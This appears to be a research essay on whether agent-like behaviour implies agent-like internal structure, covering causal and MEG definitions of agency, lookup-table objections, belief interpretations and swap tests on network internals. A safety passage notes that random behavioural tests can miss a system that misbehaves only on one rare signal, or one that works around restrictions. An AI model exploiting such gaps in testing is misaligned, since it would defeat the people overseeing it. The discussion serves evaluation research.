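Suppose two mice can read the current values of p and q. The planning mouse works out its chance of finding the cheese in each direction and picks the better one, going right if they are equal. The table mouse looks up its direction in a list of the nine combinations of p = 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 with q = 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Two of the entries are "left" and seven are "right". The two mice have the same policy map in these nine environments.

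Algorithm 1 takes only interventional distributions as input. These give the probability of each outcome when the experimenter sets some of the variables. The probabilities depend on the rules of the environment and on the policy that each mouse adopts under those rules, and both are the same for the two mice. If the experimenter overrides the policy, she replaces it with the same thing in both cases. Algorithm 1 therefore produces the same graph for both mice. Algorithm 2 takes only that graph as input, so it classes both mice's choices as decisions and the cheese as their utility.

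The argument for MEG is shorter. The system enters the formula only through its policy, and everything else comes from the environment and the hypothesised utility function. The other numerical measures also depend only on what a system does:

| Criterion | Input | Two systems get the same result if they have |
|---|---|---|
| Causal definition | Distributions under interventions | The same policy map |
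| MEG | A policy and its environment | The same policy |
| Capability-adjusted score | Returns on a task and on its subtasks | The same returns on both |
| Agents and devices | A record of observations and actions | The same record |

Kenton and colleagues write that their definition allows people to identify agents either by experiment or from a system's architecture. Using the architecture doesn't make the definition structural, because the architecture only helps to work out the system's behaviour. For example, someone who knows how the table mouse works can predict what it would do if the ice changed, and so can apply the definition without running the experiment.

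The argument applies only to the variables that someone chose to record. Planning may take longer than looking up an answer, so an experimenter who recorded response times might tell the mice apart. She could also add a variable for something inside the system, just as the detailed model of the actor–critic system includes the critic's predictions. The verdict could then depend on internal parts, but only those she had already identified and knew how to measure.

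How quickly a system adapts also gives some information about its internal structure. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt through evolution, experience, planning, or learning from others. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring this difference by intervening on different timescales. Such a test could distinguish a mouse that plans from one that needs a hundred trials to change its habits, but not from the table mouse, which also responds to a change immediately.

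### What "mechanism" means

In the causal definition, the mechanism of the mouse's choice is only r, the probability that it goes right. The planning mouse and the table mouse have the same r in every environment, so they have the same mechanism, although the definition's vocabulary can suggest that it concerns a system's inner workings.

In neuroscience and neural network research, "mechanism" usually means the process inside a system that produces its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues use the word in this sense when they contrast MEG with "mechanistic approaches", which would examine the algorithm a network has learnt. Kenton and colleagues mention that other researchers have called mechanism variables "regime indicators" and "parameter variables", and these names are less likely to mislead.

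An intervention on a mechanism therefore need not change the inside of the system. The experimenter changes the mechanism of the mouse's position by salting the ice. She could set the mechanism of its choice by any method that makes the mouse go right with the desired probability, and the causal model would be the same whether she rewired its brain or put up a fence.

### What it means to contain a model

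*Agency from a causal perspective* announces a theorem, later published by Richens and Everitt, that adaptation requires a causal model. The post says this will connect its behavioural perspective with "the agent's internal representation". If so, a system that met a behavioural criterion might also need a certain internal structure. Whether the theorem makes this connection depends on what counts as containing a model.

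Richens and Everitt conclude that a system's policies under all the changes they consider are "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, so anyone with complete access to those policies could answer any question that the model could be used to answer. They stress that this is true however the system was trained and whatever its architecture. That generality is a strength of the theorem, but it also means that the theorem gives no reason to favour one architecture over another.

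The cheese guesser shows how little structure this requires. An optimal guesser switches from right to left when m, the probability that the experimenter forces the cheese to the left, reaches 4/9. It can do this by storing the number 4/9 and the rule "say right if m is below this number". The experimenter can calculate from the stored number that q = 0.9, but the guesser itself never calculates a probability.

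The theorem still constrains the system. The experimenter couldn't have worked out q without the guesser's answers, so the information must have been in the guesser. But she had to know the payoffs and do the algebra to extract it. A guesser can therefore hold information that it has no means of using.

This matters when the task changes. Suppose a correct guess of "right" now earns twice as much as a correct guess of "left". A guesser that stored q = 0.9 and could calculate expected payoffs would now switch at m = 17/27, or about 0.63, while one that stored only 4/9 would still switch at m = 4/9. If m = 0.5, the second guesser would say "left" and earn 0.55 on average, when "right" would have earned 0.90.

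Richens and Everitt suggest that their results could explain how training on a narrow objective produces general competence, because the causal model that a system must learn for one goal is enough to find good policies for others. This assumes that the system can use its model to find those policies. The guesser that stores 4/9 satisfies the theorem's conclusion about information, but it would need a new rule for each new set of payoffs.

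Another conclusion is that robust control requires understanding, where understanding means having learnt a causal model. This follows from the theorem if learning a model only means encoding the information in it. The theorem doesn't show that the system has a separate part that represents the environment, or that it consults such a part when it acts. The post's claim about internal representation is therefore true only if any form of encoded information counts as a representation.

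### Block's objection

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) makes the classic case that behaviour doesn't settle what kind of system produced it. Behaviourists about intelligence deny what Block calls psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it.

Block's best-known example is a machine that can hold an hour's conversation. Its designers imagine every possible conversation of that length and store the ones in which the machine's side sounds sensible. Whenever someone speaks to the machine, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and gives the next reply from it. The machine would sound like an intelligent person, but Block denies that it is intelligent, because it only looks up replies.

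Block's definition of psychologism allows the two systems to be alike in everything they do and everything they would have done if their inputs had been different. His objection therefore applies to the causal definition as well as to measures of actual behaviour. Kenton and colleagues ask what a system would do in other circumstances, which excludes the rock in the pipe but not the table mouse, because its table has an entry for each change the experimenter makes.

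Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine isn't intelligent but argues that this is because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He compares the machine to a man who recites love poetry that someone is whispering to him. The words aren't really his, just as the machine's replies aren't really its own but its programmers'.

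On this view, the table mouse's choices might belong to whoever filled in the table. Kenton and colleagues say something similar about thermostats, whose designers do the adapting. But the criteria still fail as tests of the finished system, because a table that a planner filled in would respond to every intervention in the same way as an identical table that a random process filled in by luck.

### How large the table would have to be

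A common reply is that such tables are far too large to exist. The mouse's table has only nine entries, but a table's size grows exponentially with the number of facts that the best choice depends on. Suppose the mouse chooses a side and then passes through 39 gates, each of which either keeps it on its current side or sends it to the other. The cheese is at the end, on the left or the right. The gates and the cheese's position make 40 facts with two possible values each, so there are 2⁴⁰ environments, and a complete table needs about 1.1 × 10¹² entries.

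At one bit per entry, the table would take up 137 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. With 100 such facts, it would need about 10³⁰ entries, far more than all the world's computers could store.

The reply is stronger when we know the size of the system. A network with ten billion 16-bit weights can store at most 1.6 × 10¹¹ bits, about a seventh of what the table for 40 facts requires. If the network always makes the right choice, it can't be storing a separate answer for each environment.

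A network trained on a million of these environments has seen less than a millionth of the total. If it also succeeds in new ones chosen at random, it must have learnt something that carries over from those it has seen.

Both arguments require the tests to be spread over many environments. If all environments were equally common, a table that covered a tenth of them, combined with guessing in the rest, would succeed only 55% of the time. But if a thousand environments made up 99% of the tests, a table with a thousand entries would succeed more than 99% of the time. Both arguments also require the best choice to depend on the facts in a complicated way. If only the cheese's location mattered, two entries would be enough, however many other facts there were.

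The size reply therefore shows that a small system that succeeds in many varied environments isn't a lookup table, but it doesn't show that the system plans.

A planner could follow the mouse's path through all 39 gates, once for each starting side, and choose the side that leads to the cheese. This takes 78 steps and very little memory. Another system could count the gates that send the mouse to the other side, add one if the cheese is on the left, and go right if the total is even. The counting rule always makes the same choice as the planner and is at least as compact, but it never compares the outcomes of going left and going right.

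The counting rule doesn't have to track the mouse, because the system could count the gates in any order, or count several groups at once, and the running totals would then not match the mouse's position along the path. But if the system counts the gates in order, whether its running total is odd or even shows where a mouse that started on the right would be, so one could object that the rule is a form of planning. The line between planning and not planning can therefore be hard to draw, even for someone who can see every step of a calculation.

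A compact system has to exploit regularities in its environment, and planning is only one way to do so. Planning is probably the best way when there is no shortcut like counting the gates. A proof that competent systems plan would therefore have to assume that their tasks have no such shortcuts and that the systems are limited in size.

### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like architecture?

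Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, have asked whether a weaker link between behaviour and structure might hold. *Agent structure problem*, a web page from one group working on this, states the conjecture that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. According to the page, Scott Garrabrant posed the question in 2019, and it became better known after Wentworth described his own version and offered a bounty for progress.

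Garrabrant didn't think his question was well specified. He suggested that an agent-like architecture might be one that has a world model and a goal, and searches its possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal. Kenton and colleagues note that Richard Ngo requires a goal-directed system to have properties such as planning and self-awareness, and say this is a much stronger notion than the one they need.

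A lookup table that behaves like an agent seems to refute the conjecture. Garrabrant responded that the only way to produce such a table may be to use an agent to find it. He therefore allowed the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought the program to someone's attention. The last possibility covers a program that prints every possible table, because someone would have to pick out the one that behaves like an agent.

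This makes the conjecture more plausible but less useful for judging a deployed system. A theorem might show that a planner existed somewhere in a network's history without showing whether it was the network, its training process or an engineer. The causal definition has the same problem when it classes a frozen network and its training together as one agent.

A broad enough definition could also make the conjecture trivial. If anything that carries information about the environment counts as a world model, and any process that gains information about outcomes counts as a search, then almost every successful system has an agent-like architecture somewhere in its history. Even a wasp with fixed habits would qualify, because those habits come from evolution. Garrabrant said he wanted to include evolution, but thought there might be a limit to how agent-like a system's behaviour can become through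 evolution alone.

He also saw that the conjecture would be trivial if one defined agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce. The opposite approach is to look for a class of programs that one can specify equally well by their behaviour or by their code. Without further restrictions, such a class can't exclude lookup tables, because any class specified by behaviour alone must contain every program with that behaviour, including a table if the range of inputs is finite. A size limit would exclude most tables, and a probabilistic claim would allow for the remaining exceptions.

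In a comment on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), a reader suggested two possible physical counterexamples to Wentworth's version of the conjecture. The first was a pathogen, which might steer a whole human population towards coughing even though it doesn't weigh consequences. The reader added that someone who does weigh consequences might have built it. The second was a nuclear bomb, which reliably changes distant objects, but into a wide range of disordered states rather than towards a narrow target. The reader accepted that neither example really ruled the conjecture out.

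Alex Altair led a team that tried to make this question precise at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, in early 2024. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), he frames it as a filtering problem. If we take some class of systems and keep only those with agent-like behaviour, do those have agent-like structure? He then asks under which conditions they do, and whether those conditions occur naturally. The project was too short for the team to find and prove a theorem.

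The gates suggest that the conditions matter more than "probably" might imply. Saying what share of successful programs are planners requires a way to weight the programs. A natural choice is to give shorter programs more weight, because less has to be right for them to arise. But the counting rule may well be shorter than the planner, and the weighting would then favour the system without agent-like structure. Whether most successful systems plan could therefore depend on a fact about the tasks rather than about agency, namely how often they have shortcuts.

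### The case for stopping at behaviour

MEG is based on Dennett's view that agency consists in the predictable pursuit of goals. If that view is right, the criteria may not be missing anything, because how a system produces its behaviour is a separate and less important question.

There is a good argument for defining agency without requiring a particular internal structure. People recognised one another as agents long before they knew about neurons. If neuroscientists discovered that people choose most of their actions by recalling stored responses, few of us would conclude that those people don't want anything. A definition that required planning might exclude much of what skilled drivers and musicians do.

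Dennett's view also has a reasonable answer to the lookup-table objection. Someone who wants to predict a table with a trillion entries could read the entries, but assuming that the system wants the cheese would take much less effort, especially if the table is larger still. A follower of Dennett could therefore accept that the table is an agent and deny that this is a problem. Block's subject was intelligence, and calling the table an agent seems less strange than calling it intelligent, since even a simple animal may be an agent.

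Several researchers have formalised the intentional stance, Dennett's name for predicting a system by attributing beliefs and goals to it. Examples are MEG and the probability calculation of Orseau and colleagues. In *Formalising the Intentional Stance* (2024), McGregor, timorl and Virgo describe a system only by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and ask when one can interpret it as having beliefs and goals. They find that every system has such an interpretation, though it may be trivial. Having an interpretation therefore doesn't distinguish agents from other systems, and one also has to ask how useful it is.

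At least one formal definition of this kind takes internal states into account. MacDermott and colleagues describe a proposal by Biehl and Virgo for simple machines whose outputs depend on an internal state, which each new input updates. The definition depends on whether one can interpret that state as beliefs about parts of the environment that the machine can't see. Two machines with the same behaviour can have different sets of internal states, so this definition could classify them differently. But it depends only on what the states are and how they change, so it would treat a computer that calculated each change of state the same as one that looked it up.

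Dennett's account of agency is coherent, and if it is right, a theorem about agency should conclude with a behavioural criterion. Internal structure is still of interest, because predictions that assume a goal are reliable only while the system's behaviour fits that goal, and how long it does depends partly on how the system works.

### Which safety questions depend on structure

A system that reliably pursues a harmful goal is dangerous whether it plans or looks up its actions in a table. Observing behaviour is enough to find out what a system will do in situations that experimenters can create. For example, to find out whether a recommendation system adapts to how its recommendations influence users, experimenters could change how simulated users respond and see whether the system's policy changes. The same kind of experiment can show whether a system works around a new restriction or keeps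 pursuing its goal after the environment changes. *Agency from a causal perspective* proposes using such experiments to measure how robust a system is to changes in its environment and how easily its goal can be changed.

Structure matters more when nobody can test the relevant situations. As long as p is above 0.5, a network that always heads for the side where the cheese usually is makes the same choices as a network that plans, so neither criterion distinguishes them. If p fell to 0.25, the first network would keep heading for the same side, which would now usually be the wrong one. Someone who understood how the networks worked could predict this. It would be easy to test these networks at p = 0.25, but nobody can safely test whether a system would behave differently once it controlled a power grid.

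Even safe tests can cover only a small part of a large range. If a system makes the right choice in 1,000 randomly chosen gate environments, we can be 95% confident that it fails in no more than about 0.3% of all the gate environments, but that could still be more than three billion failures. If a system misbehaved only in response to one rare signal, random tests would almost certainly miss the signal, but examining the system's workings might reveal a part that checks for it.

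Changing a system's goal may also require knowing its structure. *Defining agents*, from the same site as the page on agent structure, says that detecting an agent would probably involve finding where it represents its world model and its values, and that this could help people redirect its search towards another goal. The mouse that plans its way through the gates has a part that scores each path. If a cat moved in next to the twentieth gate, a developer could make the mouse avoid the cat by changing how that part scores paths. The counting rule doesn't score paths, so the developer would have to write a new rule.

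Finally, examining internal structure could reveal goals that nobody thought to test for, which MEG can miss. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse engineering a network's learnt algorithm might show which variables its goals concern, and that the answer might still hold when the environment changes. In 2024, they judged that this kind of research was in its infancy and that behavioural measures were more practical for the time being.

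## Can a criterion look inside a trained network, and what have tests found?

A criterion can use a network's internal states, but the simplest criteria of this kind are too easy to satisfy or show only that the network contains information about a goal. To show that a network acts on a goal, an experimenter has to change its internal states and check that its behaviour changes as expected for a network with that goal.

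### Applying the existing criteria to hidden units

One approach is to apply the existing criteria to hidden units, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. Under the causal definition, a hidden unit's mechanism is the rule, set by the weights, by which it depends on earlier units. If the weights are fixed and the causal model includes the network's input, none of these rules changes when the environment does, so no unit counts as a decision.

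If the changes come before training, the criterion classes almost every unit as a decision, so it can't show which units represent a goal. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures the network's errors. If the developer changes how the loss depends on the network's output, training will usually give a unit different weights. But if nothing depends on the unit, it has no effect on the loss, so the change makes no difference to its weights. The arrow from the loss's mechanism to the unit's is therefore terminal, which makes the unit a decision under the criterion.

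MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply MEG to a network's internals by using utility functions that take its hidden states as input, but they leave this to future work. The earlier example of a network told to fetch the cheese in half of its trials and avoid it in the rest shows what this could add. If the network sees where the cheese is and always obeys, its MEG for cheese is zero. Suppose one hidden unit is 1 when the network is told to fetch and 0 when it is told to avoid. If the utility function can depend on this unit as well as on the cheese, the score rises to the maximum of 0.69. A unit fails this test if including it doesn't raise the score.

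However, the test is too easy to pass. The network may have a unit near its output that is 1 when the network is about to go right and 0 when it is about to go left. A utility function can reward ending up on the right when this unit is 1 and on the left when it is 0. Any deterministic network with such a unit then gets the maximum score, even if someone chose its moves at random.

The test also can't show whether the network uses a unit. A unit that copied the instruction but affected nothing would raise the score just as much, because MEG depends only on how well the utility function predicts the moves.

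### Interpreting internal states as beliefs

Another approach is to check whether one can consistently read a system's internal states as beliefs. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, define an interpretation map, which assigns each internal state a probability distribution over some hidden fact. An interpretation combines this map with a model of how the hidden fact changes and produces the system's inputs. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input changes the internal state, applying Bayes' rule to the old state's distribution and that input gives the new state's distribution.

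One of their examples is a machine that stores only how many more times it has observed one thing than another. A mouse could use such a counter to find cheese by smell. Suppose each whiff comes from the correct side with probability 2/3, and the mouse stores d, the number of whiffs from the right minus the number from the left. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side at the start, the odds that it is on the right are 2ᵈ to 1. At d = 3 they are 8 to 1, and another whiff from the right raises them to 16 to 1, as Bayes' rule requires. A counter that stopped at 3 could not be interpreted this way, because its odds would stay at 8 to 1 after another whiff from the right.

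The same counter also fits a model in which whiffs come from the correct side with probability 0.9, which makes the odds 9ᵈ to 1. Nothing in the counter determines which model is right. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor accept that a system can have several interpretations, and suggest that its designer's intention or its evolutionary history might be a reason to prefer one. An interpretation doesn't have to match the real environment, because a system can reason consistently from false beliefs.

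This criterion is too easy to meet, because every machine has an interpretation with a trivial model, in which there is nothing to learn. Requiring a non-trivial interpretation makes it too hard, because a machine with finitely many states can have one only if some changes of state are impossible. If noise could move the machine from any state to any other, whatever its input, the machine would have only trivial interpretations, even if this happened once in a billion steps.

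*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds goals and actions. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which a system acts to earn reward but sees only part of its environment's state. A system can be interpreted as solving a POMDP if it has a consistent interpretation of this kind and always takes the best action given the beliefs attributed to it. Biehl and Virgo propose calling the system and the POMDP together an agent. Unlike Kenton and colleagues, they don't consider how the system was made, so their definition can apply to a deployed network.

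The mouse with the counter solves the POMDP of finding the cheese if it goes right whenever d is positive and left whenever d is negative, while a mouse that does the opposite fails that POMDP but solves one in which the cheese is harmful. If the reward may be constant, every action is optimal, so nothing fails for lack of a goal. But a network that updates its beliefs only approximately, as real ones presumably do, fails every non-trivial version. Biehl and Virgo say they chose these strict conditions for precision, not realism. A later paper in the same line of research, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), interprets only a system's observable behaviour, not its internal states.

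### A good regulator theorem with beliefs

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a necessity theorem whose conclusion is an interpretation of this kind. At each step, the agent's internal state determines its action, the environment responds with a new state and a sensory input, and the input updates the agent's internal state. An observer chooses a good set, the combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. For a thermostat, it might be every combination in which the room is between 19°C and 25°C. The good set can also depend on the agent's own state, such as an animal's body temperature.

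The agent is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty part that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. Virgo and colleagues call this part a regulating set and use it to attribute beliefs to the agent. In each internal state, the agent "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that the regulating set pairs with it. These beliefs have no probabilities. After an action and an input, the new belief must include every environment state that is still possible, but it may also include others because the agent can forget information.

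By the theorem, an agent is a good regulator exactly when one can interpret it as updating its beliefs consistently and always believing that its goal is met. If the regulating set contains the current pair of states, it also contains the next pair, so the agent's new belief always includes the environment's new state, as consistent updating requires.

Virgo and colleagues point out that the interpretation can be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, yet it counts as a good regulator if it keeps the door open, so the theorem assigns it an unchanging belief about the door. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues rule out suspects.

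Suppose a mouse has cheese on one side and a trap on the other, and it succeeds if it never enters the trap. One mouse sniffs to find the cheese and then goes to it. At first it believes the cheese is on the left or the right, and sniffing narrows that belief to one side. Another mouse has a single internal state and never moves. It also avoids the trap forever, so it is an equally good regulator, but its belief always includes both sides.

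A more demanding task can rule out the trivial interpretation. Suppose success also requires the mouse to reach the cheese on its second step, wherever the cheese is. If the mouse were in the same internal state in both cases when it had to move, it would make the same move and fail in one of them. A mouse that succeeds in both must therefore be in different states, with different attributed beliefs. This argument is not in the paper, but it resembles those behind the memory theorems of Nayebi and of Yamin and colleagues.

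Even then, the theorem doesn't derive a goal, because the observer supplies the good set and the goals attributed to the agent are only that set "in disguise", as Virgo and colleagues put it. If the observer may choose any good set, every system is a good regulator, because the good set can include every combination of states. Fixing the good set in advance makes the conclusion equivalent to the premise. A system that is certain to leave the good set eventually, even after a million steps, doesn't count as a good regulator. Virgo and colleagues say that extending the theorem to random systems isn't straightforward.

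They present the interpretation as depending on the observer as well as the system, since an observer must choose the system's boundary and one of possibly many regulating sets. They suggest that one could reduce the observer's role by studying every possible choice or by scoring some choices as better than others.

### Swapping internal states

Causal abstraction offers a stricter test. An experimenter proposes a simple model in which a belief and a goal together determine the action, and matches each to a part of the network. She then runs the network on two inputs, copies the state of the "goal" part from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. The network's action should be the one the simple model predicts from the first run's belief and the second run's goal. The proposal fails if the network often does something else.

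In one run of the network that fetches or avoids cheese on instruction, the cheese is on the right and the instruction is to fetch it. In a second run, the cheese is on the left and the instruction is to avoid it. The network goes right in both. If the experimenter copies the goal from the second run into the first, the network should avoid the cheese on the right by going left, a direction it took in neither original run.

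Other pairs of runs help to rule out mistakes about what the part holds. The table shows how often the network would do what the model predicts:

| What the copied part really holds | Only the instruction differs | Only the cheese's location differs | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal, which the network uses | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A copy of the instruction, which the network doesn't use | 0% | 100% | 0% |
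| The chosen move | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The cheese's location | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Researchers more often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's internal states. A probe would predict the instruction perfectly from the unused copy, although that copy has no effect on what the network does. It could also detect the chosen move instead of the instruction. If the cheese is on the right in 90% of trials, the network usually goes right when told to fetch and left when told to avoid, so a probe that detected only the move could predict the instruction correctly 90% of the time.

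A failed swap doesn't prove that a network has no goal. The network might store the goal in two places, so that changing one copy has no effect, or the experimenter might have swapped the wrong part.

A successful swap also means little if the match between model and network can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose a network numbers the four combinations of instruction and location from 1 to 4 and looks up a move for each. No part of it holds the goal by itself, but the lookup table would pass if the experimenter defined "changing the goal" as exchanging 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. She can prevent this by allowing only simple matches, such as those that pair each part of the model with a separate group of units.

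With such a limit, the test can distinguish two networks that behave identically, which neither the causal definition nor ordinary MEG can do. But the test doesn't show that a network plans, since the goal part might only switch between two fixed rules. A test for planning would also need the model to include variables for the predicted outcome of each option, and changing those predictions would have to change the network's choice.

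### What classifiers have found in trained networks

In 2024, Xu and Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness from a language model's activations, the values of its hidden units on a given input. Their definition compares ways of generating a policy, such as choosing one at random, or choosing a reward function at random and finding a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy is more goal-directed if it is more likely to come from the second method. They consider policies for sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most situations, even more goal-directed, because earning them takes foresight.

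To extend this idea to language models, they fine-tuned copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on a set of maths problems. One copy learnt from every token (a word or part of a word) in each text, as an analogue of dense rewards, and another from one random token per text, as an analogue of sparse rewards. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two copies by their activations, then tested it on copies fine-tuned on different maths problems. It rated the copy that had learnt from one token per text as the most likely to be sparsely trained, followed by the ten-token copy and then the copy that had learnt from every token.

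Xu and Rivera report an accuracy above 70% for the dense loss. The classifier also identified a model trained by direct preference optimisation as sparsely trained, with about 66% accuracy. Direct preference optimisation gives one training signal per text.

These results suggest that the way a model was trained leaves traces in its activations. The classifier learnt to recognise a training method, so the results don't show that any of the models had a goal. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that it is hard to establish which systems are goal-directed, and that their classifiers may be detecting other features of the fine-tuning process.

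In one check, Xu and Rivera trained other classifiers on policies for a simulated taxi with 500 possible states, using the policies themselves rather than activations. They then changed 70 to 80 actions in each of several competent policies, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The altered policies should have scored lower, but the classifiers rated them about as goal-directed as before. Xu and Rivera suspect that the classifiers were measuring something like how often a policy stays in the same state.

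In 2025, Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether probes could be trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learnt. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. Once there were enough networks for a reliable result, both linear and non-linear probes did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network, but acknowledge that their choice of probe may have contributed to the failure.

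The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. If the two tasks require different answers, running a network on examples of both will show which task it learnt. The weights determine those answers, so they must contain the information even if a simple probe can't extract it. The information is also hard to find in raw weights, because reordering the units of a hidden layer changes the list of weights but not what the network does. Sorting points is also at most a very simple kind of goal.

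Neither study altered a network's internal states, so neither could show that a goal drives action.

### Could goals be impossible to find inside a network?

Rajcic and Søgaard also object more generally to looking for goals inside a system. One of their objections is that different systems can pursue the same goal by very different internal means (multiple realisability). A probe trained on some networks may therefore fail on others, and even one network may use several methods.

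This is a good objection to a universal goal detector but a weaker one to a swap test, because the experimenter can match the model to each network separately. If a network used one method in some situations and another in the rest, a match that covered only the first method would fail in the rest. Similarly, a theorem could show that every competent network has a part that plays a certain role, without specifying where the part is or how it encodes information.

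Another objection is that a goal may depend partly on what is outside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is only aware of looking for something yellow. Someone who examined its brain would find "yellow" and not "cheese". But this could be an advantage of looking inside. When the cheese is the only yellow thing in the grid, MEG can't distinguish the two goals. Finding an internal part that responded to yellow would suggest that the mouse might also run to a yellow sponge, which the investigator could then test.

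Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a 2024 study by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found that mice's brains represented progress through a task. They infer that an animal can reach a goal without representing the goal itself. If so, an experimenter who looks only for a stored description of the desired outcome could miss how the animal reaches it. The experimenter could instead propose a model with a progress variable and check whether changing that variable makes the animal or network act as if it were at a different stage of the task.

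They are open to a milder view, that measures of goals rest on useful but imperfect assumptions, as long as researchers state those assumptions. They suggest watching how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations of many agents, but admit that such simulations may become outdated as people use AI systems in new ways.

### What a proof would have to assume

Competence can imply some of these criteria, but the ones that follow easily say little about goals:

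| Criterion | Does competence imply it? |
|---|---|
| High MEG when utilities can depend on hidden states | Yes, if the task's own utility function is allowed and the task is hard enough |
| The interpretation given by Virgo and colleagues' 2025 theorem | Yes, for perfect regulators, but it may be trivial |
| Different internal states where different actions are needed | Yes, if no single action works |
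| Exact solution of a non-trivial POMDP | No, because approximate updating can be good enough |
| Separate parts for belief and goal that pass swap tests | No, because a lookup table can be equally competent |

Nayebi comes close to deriving a stored goal. He applies his memory theorem to "regimes", hidden conditions that change which choice is best. Suppose the cheese is sometimes nutritious and sometimes poisonous, and only earlier observations show which. To bet well on whether eating it will have a good outcome, a mouse must remember which condition applies. If the conditions change a 75–25 bet into a 25–75 bet, a mouse with an average regret of 0.02 can confuse them in at most 6% of the cases on which it is evaluated. Nayebi compares such memories to emotions, because they can influence behaviour across many tasks.

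The theorem defines memory as whatever carries the past's influence on choices, so the mouse acts on this information as well as storing it. But the result is about the mouse's memory as a whole, and doesn't show that one part holds the condition and another holds the cheese's location. Nayebi also proves an "informational modularity" result, which shows that when tests fall into separate groups, memory must preserve the distinctions each group requires. It doesn't show that memory must keep those distinctions in separate places.

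An assumption about architecture would fill this gap. Suppose one part of the network depends only on the instruction, and the instruction affects the rest of the network only through that part. Copying that part from one run to another then puts the network in exactly the state it would have been in if it had received the other instruction. If the network makes the right move at least 95% of the time for every combination of instruction and location, it must therefore make the predicted move at least 95% of the time after every swap.

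This small original theorem covers imperfect networks with fixed weights, and some competent systems don't satisfy its conclusion. But the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about architecture, and the goal still comes from an instruction. The assumption also doesn't fit a typical language model, which processes its instructions and its description of the situation as one text and can mix them at every layer.

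A limit on size could replace part of that assumption. A lookup table for 1,000 instructions in 1,000 situations needs a million entries, but a network that represented instructions and situations separately might need only 2,000 items and a rule for combining them. A limit between these numbers would exclude the full table but not every other compact method, so the proof would also have to show that no such method works without separate parts.

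Assumptions about training could narrow the possibilities further. Nayebi's result about matching memory states already applies only to systems that remember nothing unnecessary, and one would have to show that training produces such systems. Success on new combinations of instructions and situations would also be evidence against a memorised table, but a proof would require knowing which kinds of solution the training method favours when several fit the same data.
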